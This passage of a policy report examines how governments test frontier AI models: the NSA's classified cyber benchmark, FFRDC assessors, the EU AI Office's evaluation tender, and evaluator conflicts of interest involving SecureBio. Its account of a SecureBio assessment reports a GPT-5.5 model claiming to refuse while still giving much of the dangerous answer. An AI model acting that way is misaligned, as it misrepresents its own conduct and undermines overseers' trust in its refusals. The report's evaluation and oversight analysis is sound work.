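President Trump gave the NSA formal authority in this area on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. The order requires security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It covers only cyber abilities, so nuclear, chemical and biological tests stay under the older arrangements.

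Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly develop the benchmark in consultation with the White House and NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting other officials, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether this determination covers the threshold, the status of each model or both. The order doesn't name DOE or its laboratories, although the agencies may bring in others.

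If a model meets the threshold, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out treating any of this as a compulsory licence.

A developer can refuse to hand over a model early, but it can't stop the NSA from assessing a model the agency can already access. The agencies also decide whether to tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA would label models using "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA may also benefit from applying the label widely, since it can ask to see each newly covered model early.

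The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline but kept it secret. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". But neither the government nor a developer has to publish a result or confirm that a test took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

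Some of this secrecy is justified, because detailed hacking tests could show criminals which attacks work, and developers could train their models to do well on published questions. But secrecy also makes errors hard to correct, even after a result becomes public. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official gave a milder account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model had found certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Outsiders had no published report they could use to check either account.

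The order provided no new money, and it was unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems could attract attackers. The White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, so CAISI or someone else would have to test those separately.

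CAISI's position looks weaker under the order, since its parent agency is only one of several that the security agencies consult. Shortly before the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Reports soon followed that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and Senator Ted Budd raised them in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). If the reports were right, the public lost one of its few official sources of information on frontier models while the government was building a secret source of its own.

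### The proposal for outside assessors

The proposal to use FFRDCs as assessors comes from an October 2026 memo that Mingyan Liu wrote for the Federation of American Scientists. They would test models against the NSA's benchmark, so that the office making the decision would not also produce the evidence. Liu named four candidates:

- the MITRE Corporation's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
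- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four already do cyber or AI work for the security agencies.

The process would begin when a developer volunteered a model. The Defense Department would assign the test to an FFRDC, which would get access directly from the developer. Its staff would run the model in an isolated environment, keep complete logs and record the software versions they used. They would then send the department a classified report stating, for each threshold, whether the model exceeded it, did not exceed it or was "undetermined". The NSA's director would decide based on the report.

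The third verdict would let testers who run out of time say so, instead of presenting a weak test as evidence that the model is safe. With complete logs, another team could later check whether the first team had tried hard enough.

Liu modelled the process on FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. Under FedRAMP, accredited assessors examine a service and write a report, and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. The cloud company normally hires the assessor, but under Liu's proposal the Defense Department would pay, so the assessor would not need to please the company it is testing.

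The centres still need to please the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so if the centre's scientists concluded that the NSA's benchmark was badly designed, they would have to tell the agency that funds them. The other three centres have sponsors in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu treats these relationships mainly as an advantage. She concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated", but thinks using the centres would still be better than having the NSA check models against its own standard.

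She is probably right. A separate team can catch an arithmetic mistake, a badly configured model or an unfair comparison between two companies, and its scientists may feel freer to report one than the NSA employees who designed the test. The team would help less with disagreements about where the threshold should be, because it would have to use the agencies' benchmark. It would also help if a second FFRDC, with a sponsor outside the Defense Department, occasionally repeated a test without seeing the first result.

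The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has criticised poor oversight of FFRDCs, contracts awarded without competition and centres that drift beyond their original purpose. Liu replies that these problems don't significantly reduce the centres' technical ability. That may be true, but the proposal is mainly meant to improve oversight, so a poorly supervised assessor would be a serious weakness.

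Cost is another difficulty. The memo's full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The FFRDCs would do about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. At the later annual cost, that is about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. These are rough planning figures, and Liu says the department would need a formal estimate.

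The plan would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years, including time to build secure systems and write reports. Congress currently lets the Defense Department buy up to 6,053 staff-years of FFRDC work each year. The plan would use less than 1% of that, but the department would have to take the time from other projects unless Congress raised the limit.

The first-year cost would be at least three times CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million. Congress could give that money to CAISI instead. Liu argues that CAISI has too few staff to produce enough evaluations within 30 days, and that the order is meant to keep authority with the security agencies. The staff shortage results largely from CAISI's budget, so more money could ease it. The stronger argument for FFRDCs is that they already have secure facilities and people with clearances, which CAISI could not acquire quickly even with more money.

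Delay may be harder to fix. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The median gap between a leading developer's releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to one tracker (R&D World, 2026). Even a 30-day review would take up more than half of that gap, and a 90-day review would often still be running when the developer's next model was ready.

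An outside assessor would use some of those 30 days for handovers. Suppose the Defense Department took five days to assign the test, the FFRDC five to get the model running, and the NSA five to read the report and decide. That would leave 15 days for testing and writing, which is enough for AISI's lightest automated tests but not for its most intensive ones. The department could save time by placing a standing order for a year's tests and having the FFRDC prepare its systems before a model arrived.

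The proposal would do little about secrecy. Liu argues that developers may decline to take part because they can't see the benchmark or check that the NSA treats companies equally. If FFRDCs took part, developers would know that someone outside the NSA had done the testing, but they still could not see the questions, and the public would not see the report. The government could publish a short notice after each test, naming the model version and the assessor and saying whether the NSA's director had accepted the assessor's verdict. This would reveal little about hacking methods, and it would let Congress see if the director kept overruling the assessors.

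The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a new FFRDC for AI, sponsored by the Commerce Department. That laboratory could check cyber tests without depending on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. But it would first have to hire cleared specialists and open secure facilities, so the existing FFRDCs could almost certainly start sooner.

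## The European Commission's six-lot tender

AISI and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The results of a test that a contractor wrote or ran may therefore become evidence for fining a developer.

In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth a little over €9 million for contractors to help the AI Office with this work. It divided the tender into six contracts, or lots.

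### How a test can lead to a fine

*Article 92*, the European Commission's copy of that part of the Act, gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office can check whether a developer is following the rules if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

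The Commission may appoint experts who meet the Act's independence criteria to evaluate a model on its behalf. Winning a lot in the tender doesn't by itself make a company one of these experts. AI Office staff could run a contractor's test themselves, or ask the contractor to run it on a model that anyone can use. But if the contractor's employees needed a developer's source code, the Commission would probably have to appoint them as experts first.

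A regulation with the detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power to fine. It covers how developers must provide access, how the Commission selects experts and how a developer can respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft would let the Commission require access to a model's source code, hosting infrastructure and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). With the weights, testers could run the model on their own computers, so the developer would never see the test questions.

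Suppose a developer reports that its model gives no serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the AI Office doubts it. The AI Office would normally start by requesting information. If the answers were inadequate, it would consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board, perhaps discuss the matter with the developer, and then demand access to the model. Its staff or appointed experts would test the model. If the model proved more dangerous than the developer claimed, the Commission could ask for better safeguards or limits on the model's availability. It could also open proceedings for a fine.

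The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can fine them only for intentional or negligent failures. It doesn't penalise a developer merely because its model has a dangerous ability. In the example, a high score on a biology test would matter because it contradicted the developer's own assessment. The Commission would still have to show that the developer had been at least negligent.

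The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, more than 60 times the value of the whole tender. The developer could easily afford to hire its own biologists and statisticians to look for faults in the test. AISI's and CAISI's tests don't have to withstand that kind of challenge.

The AI Office may, however, get access later than AISI and CAISI do. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes. The AI Office may therefore be unable to require access until a model is released.

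### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets similar tasks for five of the six lots, each covering one kind of risk. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office on how an AI model might cause harm. The workshops produce a risk model, specific scenarios and thresholds. In biology, a scenario might involve someone with a little laboratory training who uses an AI model to grow a dangerous virus. The threshold might be the amount of help from the model at which the AI Office should start to worry.

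The contractors also write new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. The public tests cost less and let the AI Office compare its results with those of other evaluators.

Each contractor also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. The AI Office can order more complex work as needed, including red-teaming and uplift studies. It also gets regular briefings on new models, incidents and ways to elicit more of a model's capabilities. The exact mix of work varies by lot.

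The sixth lot is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The Commission wanted an interface that could handle many kinds of benchmark. If it works, AI Office staff might be able to run tests from the other lots without the contractors who wrote them.

These tasks cover almost everything in the first section's table except the published conclusion. AISI mostly bought the later steps, such as questions, volunteers and grading, while the Commission also asked its contractors to help with the threat model. This should prevent mismatched questions like those in the invented chemistry case, but it gives the contractors more influence over what the AI Office treats as dangerous.

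### The winners and the money

The winners of two lots have announced their selection. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and red-teaming, leads the group for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Technopolis Group, a research and policy consultancy, is working on the lot for sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI affects society, such as damage to democratic processes (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

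| Lot | Subject | Lead contractor | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI | SecureBio and SaferAI as partners; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Unclear | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
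| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Tests of AI agents | Unclear | Unclear |

In Lot 1, SecureBio will adapt its virology test for the Commission, write new biology tests for threats that current tests miss, and compare models' scores with those of human experts. It will also check quality and build software to make testing more consistent, according to SecureBio (2026). SecureBio already works for CAISI under the ordering agreement described earlier. Sharing a contractor could make European and American results easier to compare, but a mistake in SecureBio's questions could mislead both governments.

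None of these announcements gives the value of individual lots, and the published totals differ. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9.08 million before it opened. When it opened in July 2025, licitatia.ro (2025), a Romanian site that lists public tenders, gave an estimated value of €9.33 million. Both figures predate the bids, so the amounts in the signed contracts could be lower. The EU's Digital Europe Programme funds the tender, as Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

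If the Commission had split the €9.33 million evenly, each lot would get about €1.56 million, or roughly €520,000 a year for three years. The six organisations sharing Lot 1 would then average about €86,000 a year each, which might pay for one specialist at each organisation but leave little for a laboratory study. The actual split may be quite different, perhaps with more set aside for the expensive lots. However the money was split, the whole tender is worth less than half the total listed value of AISI's fifteen contracts.

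### Six months before enforcement

*Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (MLex, 2025) reported the tender on 2 May 2025. At that stage, interested companies could sign up to hear more. The call for bids followed in July.

| Date | Step | Days before enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | MLex reports the tender | 457 |
| 10 July 2025 | Call for bids | 388 |
| 25 August 2025 | Deadline for bids | 342 |
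| January 2026 | Technopolis holds its first meeting with the AI Office | 183 to 213 |
| 2 February 2026 | FAR.AI announces that it has won Lot 1 | 181 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 0 |

Technopolis started between 129 and 159 days after the deadline for bids. That is much slower than most of AISI's call-offs and about as slow as its open tender for chemistry tests. The Commission had six competitions to judge at once, which may explain some of the delay. It had also lost time earlier, when 69 days passed between the first report and the call for bids. If it had opened the tender in early May and then moved at the same pace, the contractors would have had over a third more working time before enforcement began.

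As it was, they had six or seven months. If the Lot 1 group had spent two months on workshops and thresholds, two writing tests, and two having experts answer the questions and correct mistakes, it would have finished at the end of July, with no time for a laboratory uplift study or for the AI Office to check the work. The AI Office could have had SecureBio's virology test much sooner because it already existed, but new private tests would have been much harder to have ready by August.

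The rules on access were also unfinished. In April 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on its draft regulation, including the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The contractors therefore had to start designing tests before they knew what access the AI Office would have, and a test that needs a model's weights is of little use if the Office can only send the model questions.

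August 2026 was not a hard deadline. FAR.AI's work runs for three years and Technopolis's until the end of 2028, so most of the contract time fell after that date. The AI Office was also able to begin enforcement by asking for documents.

### Setting the threshold and running the test

The main objection to the tender is that the same contractor can influence both the risk thresholds and the judgement of whether a model exceeds them. FAR.AI expects to produce thresholds for CBRN risks, build benchmarks and assess frontier models. A developer could reasonably complain that the contractor measuring how much help its model gives also decided how much is acceptable.

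This matters even if the contractor is honest, because several reasonable testing choices could put the same model above or below a threshold. Suppose the contractor proposes that a model is worrying if it answers at least 60% of 200 difficult biology questions correctly. A new model scores 56% with one attempt at each question, and 64% if it can make several attempts and choose its best answer. The contractor also helps to write the procedure that sets the number of attempts. With 200 questions, luck alone could move the score by about seven percentage points in either direction.

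A developer might also claim that a contractor was too strict. Shortly before enforcement began, SaferAI, one of FAR.AI's partners, helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, summarised the message as "use the powers, actively and early" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

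The letter's call for penalties "in appropriate circumstances" isn't extreme, and it doesn't show that SaferAI would distort a test. But lawyers for a developer facing a €600 million fine would almost certainly bring it up.

Technopolis has a different kind of overlap, because before it won its lot it helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. It will now develop tests and a "technical compliance toolkit" to support enforcement. Its work on the Code should help it design tests that fit the Code, but may also make it slower to notice any flaws in it.

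Like contractors, AI developers are outsiders with influence over the rules. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The Commission maintained that everyone had equal opportunities to take part. If developers can comment on draft rules, it seems fair for specialists without a model to sell to have some influence too.

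The Commission could reply that it still makes the decisions itself. The notice describes the thresholds as "informing further work on evaluations", so they have no legal force of their own. AI Office staff take part in the workshops and can reject a proposed threshold. The Commission alone decides whether to impose a fine, after hearing from the developer.

This reply is legally correct, but its practical value depends on the expertise of the AI Office's staff. An official who can't judge whether the threshold should be 60% or 50%, or how many attempts the model should have, can only accept the contractor's conclusion or ignore it.

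The strength of the objection also depends on timing. If the AI Office fixes the threshold and procedure in March and a developer releases a new model in October, the contractor can't have chosen either to suit that model. The objection is much stronger if the contractor can suggest a new threshold after seeing the model's score. The AI Office could partly answer it by keeping a dated record of every threshold and every later change.

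It could also have one company propose thresholds and another run the tests. But the testers might then misunderstand what a threshold was for, and there are few organisations to choose from, as FAR.AI's place on two of the lots suggests.

A better compromise is to let one contractor do both jobs for routine monitoring, and to bring in someone else when a result might lead to a fine. AI Office staff could repeat the test themselves, or the Commission could appoint experts from outside the contractor's group. This would cost more, but only in the few cases where a developer has a lot to lose.

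### Private tests and the right to reply

A developer that faces a fine can see the Commission's file and comment on its preliminary findings. This is much better for the developer than the NSA's classified benchmark, but it is hard to reconcile with keeping the tests private to the Commission. If the file includes the questions, the developer could train its next model on them, but without them it can't check whether the listed answers are right.

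The regulation has rules on both access to the file and confidential information, so the Commission may be able to give a developer limited access to the test questions. In competition cases, it sometimes lets a company's outside lawyers and economists study confidential data in a closed room. It could let a developer's outside biologists see the questions on similar terms.

The AI Office could also prepare for this when it orders a test. If a contractor wrote 400 questions and divided them at random into two equal sets, the AI Office could use one set in a case and show it to the developer, and keep the other secret for the next model. This would roughly double the cost of writing the questions, a serious drawback on a budget of this size, but replacing the whole test after every case would cost more.

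### Enforcement by late 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including how developers use independent outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

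The AI Office didn't need a contractor's test for any of this, because it was asking for documents and explanations. The contractors could still have helped, since someone who had spent six months on biological threats would know what to ask a developer and could tell a careful risk assessment from a superficial one. It is unclear whether the AI Office asked for their help, or whether it had begun an Article 92 evaluation by the end of the year. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office could evaluate the model next, which would be the first real occasion to use the private tests.

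The AI Office is also looking at other ways of using outside evaluators. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence they should have, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks for expert advice on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a developer for a time. Unlike a contractor with a set of questions, an embedded evaluator could see how a developer tests its own models.

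More staff of its own would help the AI Office check this work. In July 2026 it invited applications for about 40 contract agents, who are temporary EU employees, to work on enforcing the Act. Some of the posts are for technology specialists (European Commission, 2026). But the AI Office planned to fill the posts during 2027, and only if the budget allowed, so the first hires would start at least five months after enforcement began and about a year after the contractors started.

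## Conflict-of-interest rules and an evaluator hired by developers and governments

SecureBio, a partner in the Commission's Lot 1 group, also tests models for the companies that make them and has a contract with CAISI. Procurement lawyers call this kind of overlap an organisational conflict of interest, which exists when a supplier's other work or interests could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage over rivals.

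SecureBio is a useful case because its government work is public and it has written openly about its funders. Working for both developers and governments is not evidence of bias. There is no evidence that SecureBio has softened a finding to please a client, and one of its reports suggests the opposite.

### Who pays SecureBio

In their review of 2025, Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio and its AI team, say that SecureBio assessed models for developers before release, measured how human experts did on the same tests, and checked the quality of evaluations. It also supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to filter the training data for several frontier models.

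All the leading American developers cite SecureBio's tests in their published model documentation or risk management plans. Epoch AI found that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was one of the three public benchmarks developers used most often to assess biological risk. According to *SecureBio*, an online summary of what Anthropic published about its Claude Mythos Preview model, SecureBio developed a set of long virology tasks with Deloitte and Signature Science. Three of CAISI's five suppliers of chemical and biological tests have therefore worked together on a test that Anthropic uses.

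SecureBio's ties to OpenAI are especially close. In April 2026, OpenAI gave it a week to test two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off, and covered the cost of the assessment. Later that year, the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to speed up its detection programme, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards.

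The grant is about 52 times the value of CAISI's one known order from SecureBio. It is five times the $3.43 million that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended for the same programme.

| Client or funder | What SecureBio does with the money or access | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Assesses unreleased models | Costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment; sum unclear |
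| Several frontier developers | Licenses tests to them; supplied material for filtering training data | Unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation | Detects pathogens | $17.2 million |
| Coefficient Giving | Detects pathogens; develops AI tests | At least $3.47 million, plus a later multi-year grant |
| CAISI | Biological research and development | $331,800 |
| European Commission | Writes and adapts biology tests, with partners | Share of Lot 1 unclear |

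SecureBio said that its detection and AI teams have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, that only the detection team may use the foundation's money, and that the grant does not restrict what anyone at SecureBio may publish. These are real safeguards, but both teams belong to the same nonprofit, so an executive who wanted the detection programme to grow would still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

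The GPT-5.5 assessment offers a partial test of this worry, because SecureBio published it while the foundation was still considering the grant. SecureBio reported that the model sometimes said it was refusing and then gave much of the dangerous answer anyway. In one planning task, the model said it was refusing in every run but still scored points. SecureBio also reported that the model might help experts plan sophisticated work. It said it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

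The pending grant evidently did not stop the AI team from publishing criticism. But this is one report, and it also praised the model's "relatively robust refusals". Nobody can compare it with what an evaluator without ties to OpenAI would have written after the same week of access.

### The three American categories

*Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets out the American rules, which apply to nonprofits as well as companies and to any kind of purchase, so SecureBio's charitable status does not exempt it. Officials must look for conflicts as early as possible and avoid, neutralise or reduce any significant one before they award a contract. Before refusing a supplier because of a conflict, they must explain why and let it respond, according to SamSearch (2026), a contracting website. Senior officials can waive the rules when that serves the government's interest.

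Legal decisions about subpart 9.5 have sorted conflicts into three categories, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*:

- Unequal access to information: the government gives a supplier private information that would help it win a contract. For example, a firm that handles the paperwork on NIST's finished contracts might see a rival's prices and then bid against that rival.
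- Biased ground rules: a supplier helps to write the requirements for a contract that it might then compete for. A company could draft the specification for a cyber range and, deliberately or not, describe the range it already sells.
- Impaired objectivity: a supplier has a stake in what it is judging. An agency might hire a consultancy to evaluate software that the consultancy's own subsidiary makes.

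In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring regulators to define these categories in the regulation and write standard contract clauses for them. The regulators published a proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 17 March. They had made an earlier proposal in 2011 and withdrawn it ten years later.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Regulators issued model text for agencies to use until permanent rules are in place, and GSA adopted it for its own purchases from 3 November 2025. According to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* (Koses, 2025), the rewrite kept subpart 9.5 and only put it into plainer language. It did not include the January proposal, which *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 3* (Koses, 2025) left to "subsequent policy". NIST follows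 the Commerce Department's version, which may differ in its details from GSA's.

The permanent rules began to appear in June 2026, when the White House budget office announced the first of three releases (OMB (2026)). According to Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, regulators planned twelve proposed rules, and the first four covered 20 parts of the regulation. Those parts did not include Part 9, which contains the existing conflict rules. The January proposal would have moved those rules to Part 3, and regulators did propose a new Part 3 in June, but the summary in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* mentions no section on organisational conflicts. So in mid-2026 an official buying a model test still had to rely on the older general principles, without the standard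 definitions and clauses that Congress had asked for in 2022.

The January proposal might not have covered SecureBio's order anyway. It would have exempted contracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold, which rose to $350,000 on 1 October 2025. SecureBio's $331,800 order took effect 16 days later. But the proposal would also have covered basic ordering agreements, so lawyers could argue over whether to compare the threshold with the value of the order or of the $3 million agreement it was placed under.

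### Knowledge of unreleased models

SecureBio sometimes knows what a model can do before the government does. Suppose that in April 2026 CAISI had asked its five suppliers for quotes to test GPT-5.5. SecureBio had already connected its tests to the model and seen how it refused requests, so it could have offered a lower price and a faster start than its rivals.

This would not be unequal access to information in the American sense, though it seems unfair to the other four. The January proposal counted only information that came directly or indirectly from the government, and specifically excluded what a supplier learns through its private business contacts. CAISI might even see SecureBio's head start as a good reason to hire it.

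The category would apply if the information came from CAISI. For example, CAISI might show SecureBio the weaknesses of its current virology tests under one order and then invite all five suppliers to bid for a replacement. CAISI could solve this by giving the other four suppliers the same briefing.

SecureBio could also tell a developer which threats CAISI was studying, and the developer could then prepare its model for tests on those subjects. The American categories deal poorly with this risk because the developer is not competing for CAISI's contract. CAISI would have to rely on confidentiality terms and SecureBio's good conduct.

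A developer's confidentiality terms can also create a conflict. Suppose SecureBio learns during a private assessment that a model's safeguards are weak, and the developer later tells the AI Office that they are strong. If the AI Office asks the Lot 1 group for a briefing, SecureBio's staff may know that the claim is wrong but have no right to say so. SecureBio publishes its own reports when it considers disclosure appropriate, and it does not let developers remove unfavourable findings. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, so the dispute would probably be over what counts as confidential.

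### Writing a test that clients will face

In American law, the term "biased ground rules" applies only when a supplier influences the competition for another government contract. It does not cover the problem of SecureBio writing a government test that its own clients, such as OpenAI, will have to take, because doing well on a virology test does not win them a contract.

SecureBio could fall into this category in a different way. Mueller and Donoughe say they briefed CAISI staff working on biology-related standards. If CAISI paid SecureBio to draft a specification for virology tests and the specification closely resembled the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio would have an unfair advantage when CAISI bought the tests. An unpaid briefing is much less of a problem, since other evaluators can give one too. Experienced suppliers also have what the January proposal called a "natural advantage",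 which is not unfair in itself.

When a developer is also the evaluator's client, the main danger is that it already knows the test. Suppose SecureBio gives a government a 200-question test that includes 60 questions from a set it licenses to one developer. The developer never trains its model on those questions, but it checks the model's total score on the licensed set each month and keeps the versions that do best. By release, the model answers 80% of the 60 questions correctly and 50% of the rest, for an overall score of 59%. An equally capable model from a developer without a licence scores 50%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the overlap between the two sets of questions, even though nobody broke a rule.

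SecureBio takes several precautions against this. It keeps some questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. When it runs a private test for a developer, it shares only summary results, not the answers. Its terms also ban developers from training on its tests. In the example, a comparison with the private questions would probably reveal the problem if someone at the government asked to see it.

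A government can avoid most of the problem by paying for new questions and keeping the right to decide who else sees them. Most developers have already had a chance to study the existing virology test, so the Commission's new tests would be more persuasive if it wants to prove that a developer underestimated a danger.

### Judging a client's model

Impaired objectivity fits SecureBio's situation best. When it evaluates an OpenAI model for a government, it is judging the product of a company that has paid it before and might hire it again. SecureBio refuses any payment that depends on the result of an assessment, which removes the most direct incentive for bias, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

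One example in the January proposal is a contractor that advises a regulator while working for a client that the agency regulates. Under the proposal, a conflict is more likely if the same employees do both jobs at once. The example fits SecureBio's position in Brussels better than in Washington, because the AI Office enforces the law on developers while CAISI tests models by agreement. However, the proposal covered only American contracts.

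SecureBio also has a stake in some models because it helped to shape them. If a developer used SecureBio's list of dangerous topics to filter training data, a low score on a SecureBio virology test is partly SecureBio's own success. A subject missing from the list could well be missing from the test too, since the same people may have overlooked it both times. This problem would remain even if the evaluator were honest and the developer stopped paying it.

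The risk also depends on how much judgement the task needs. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, and a government chemist or biologist could check the answer key. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the models, then described how willing and knowledgeable the models seemed. An expert who wanted to favour a client could do so much more easily in that description than in a score.

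### The remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. SecureBio states in its public reports whether it received funding, and a government could require every supplier to list its developer clients and keep the list current. The government would lose no expertise, because it could still hire suppliers that work for developers. But readers would have to guess how much the money affected the evaluation. Developers may also object if the list reveals an unannounced model.

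A firewall separates people inside an organisation so that information does not pass between them. According to the January proposal, it can include separate offices, limits on computer access, confidentiality agreements and separate pay arrangements. A firewall would help with the unequal-access problem, because SecureBio's government team could keep CAISI's plans from the staff who work with developers. It would do less to reduce the financial conflict of interest, since everyone would still work for an organisation that wants to keep its clients.

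A firewall is also harder for a small team to staff. If SecureBio had to divide the three scientists who questioned GPT-5.5 between government and developer work, one side would get a single expert, and neither side could easily check its conclusions with a colleague who knew a different branch of virology. The existing division between detection and AI is much less of a burden because those teams already do different work.

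With recusal, SecureBio would keep its contract but stay out of any decision about a recent client's model. FAR.AI or another partner in the Lot 1 group could do the grading instead. The January proposal allowed this as long as the supplier with the conflict had no influence over the replacement's work. But SecureBio has many clients. If the AI Office wanted to test two models from each of five developers, and SecureBio had recently worked for four of them, it could grade only two of the ten models. Its partners would have to judge the other eight models' virology answers without their main virology experts.

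Recusal is more practical if it covers only the final judgement. SecureBio could write the questions and answer keys before anyone knew which models would be tested, then have someone else run and grade the tests. A mistake in the answer key would still affect the result, but SecureBio could not easily design it to affect one particular developer.

Excluding suppliers that have worked for developers is the clearest protection against conflicts of interest, but it also loses the most expertise. If CAISI refused to use any supplier that had helped to write tests for Anthropic, it would lose at least SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, three of its five suppliers. The other two, Battelle and Frontier Design Group, would remain eligible only if they had not done similar work. A strict ban would therefore exclude people for having the experience with frontier models that NIST required.

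A milder option is a temporary ban, under which a supplier could agree not to work for developers until the government had stopped using a particular test. But the government would have to pay enough to replace the lost income, and few evaluators would give up their private clients for a share of the Commission's small budget.

The January proposal also allowed officials to accept some risk of impaired objectivity if the benefits outweighed it and the agency could supervise the work. Accepting that risk is probably sensible for most routine tests, as long as evaluators fully disclose their conflicts and recuse themselves from final judgements about current clients. For a test that might lead to a fine, the Commission should pay for graders who have done no recent work for any developer, even if they are slower or less experienced.

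American law already has a stricter rule for contractors that test products for an official list of approved suppliers. Agencies must choose testers who are "not expected to benefit from an absence of additional qualified sources", according to the marked-up copy of the rules in the law firm Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025). This prevents a company from failing its competitors' products. The rule does not apply to AI models, but CAISI could write a similar one for evaluators with a stake in the result.

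### British and European rules

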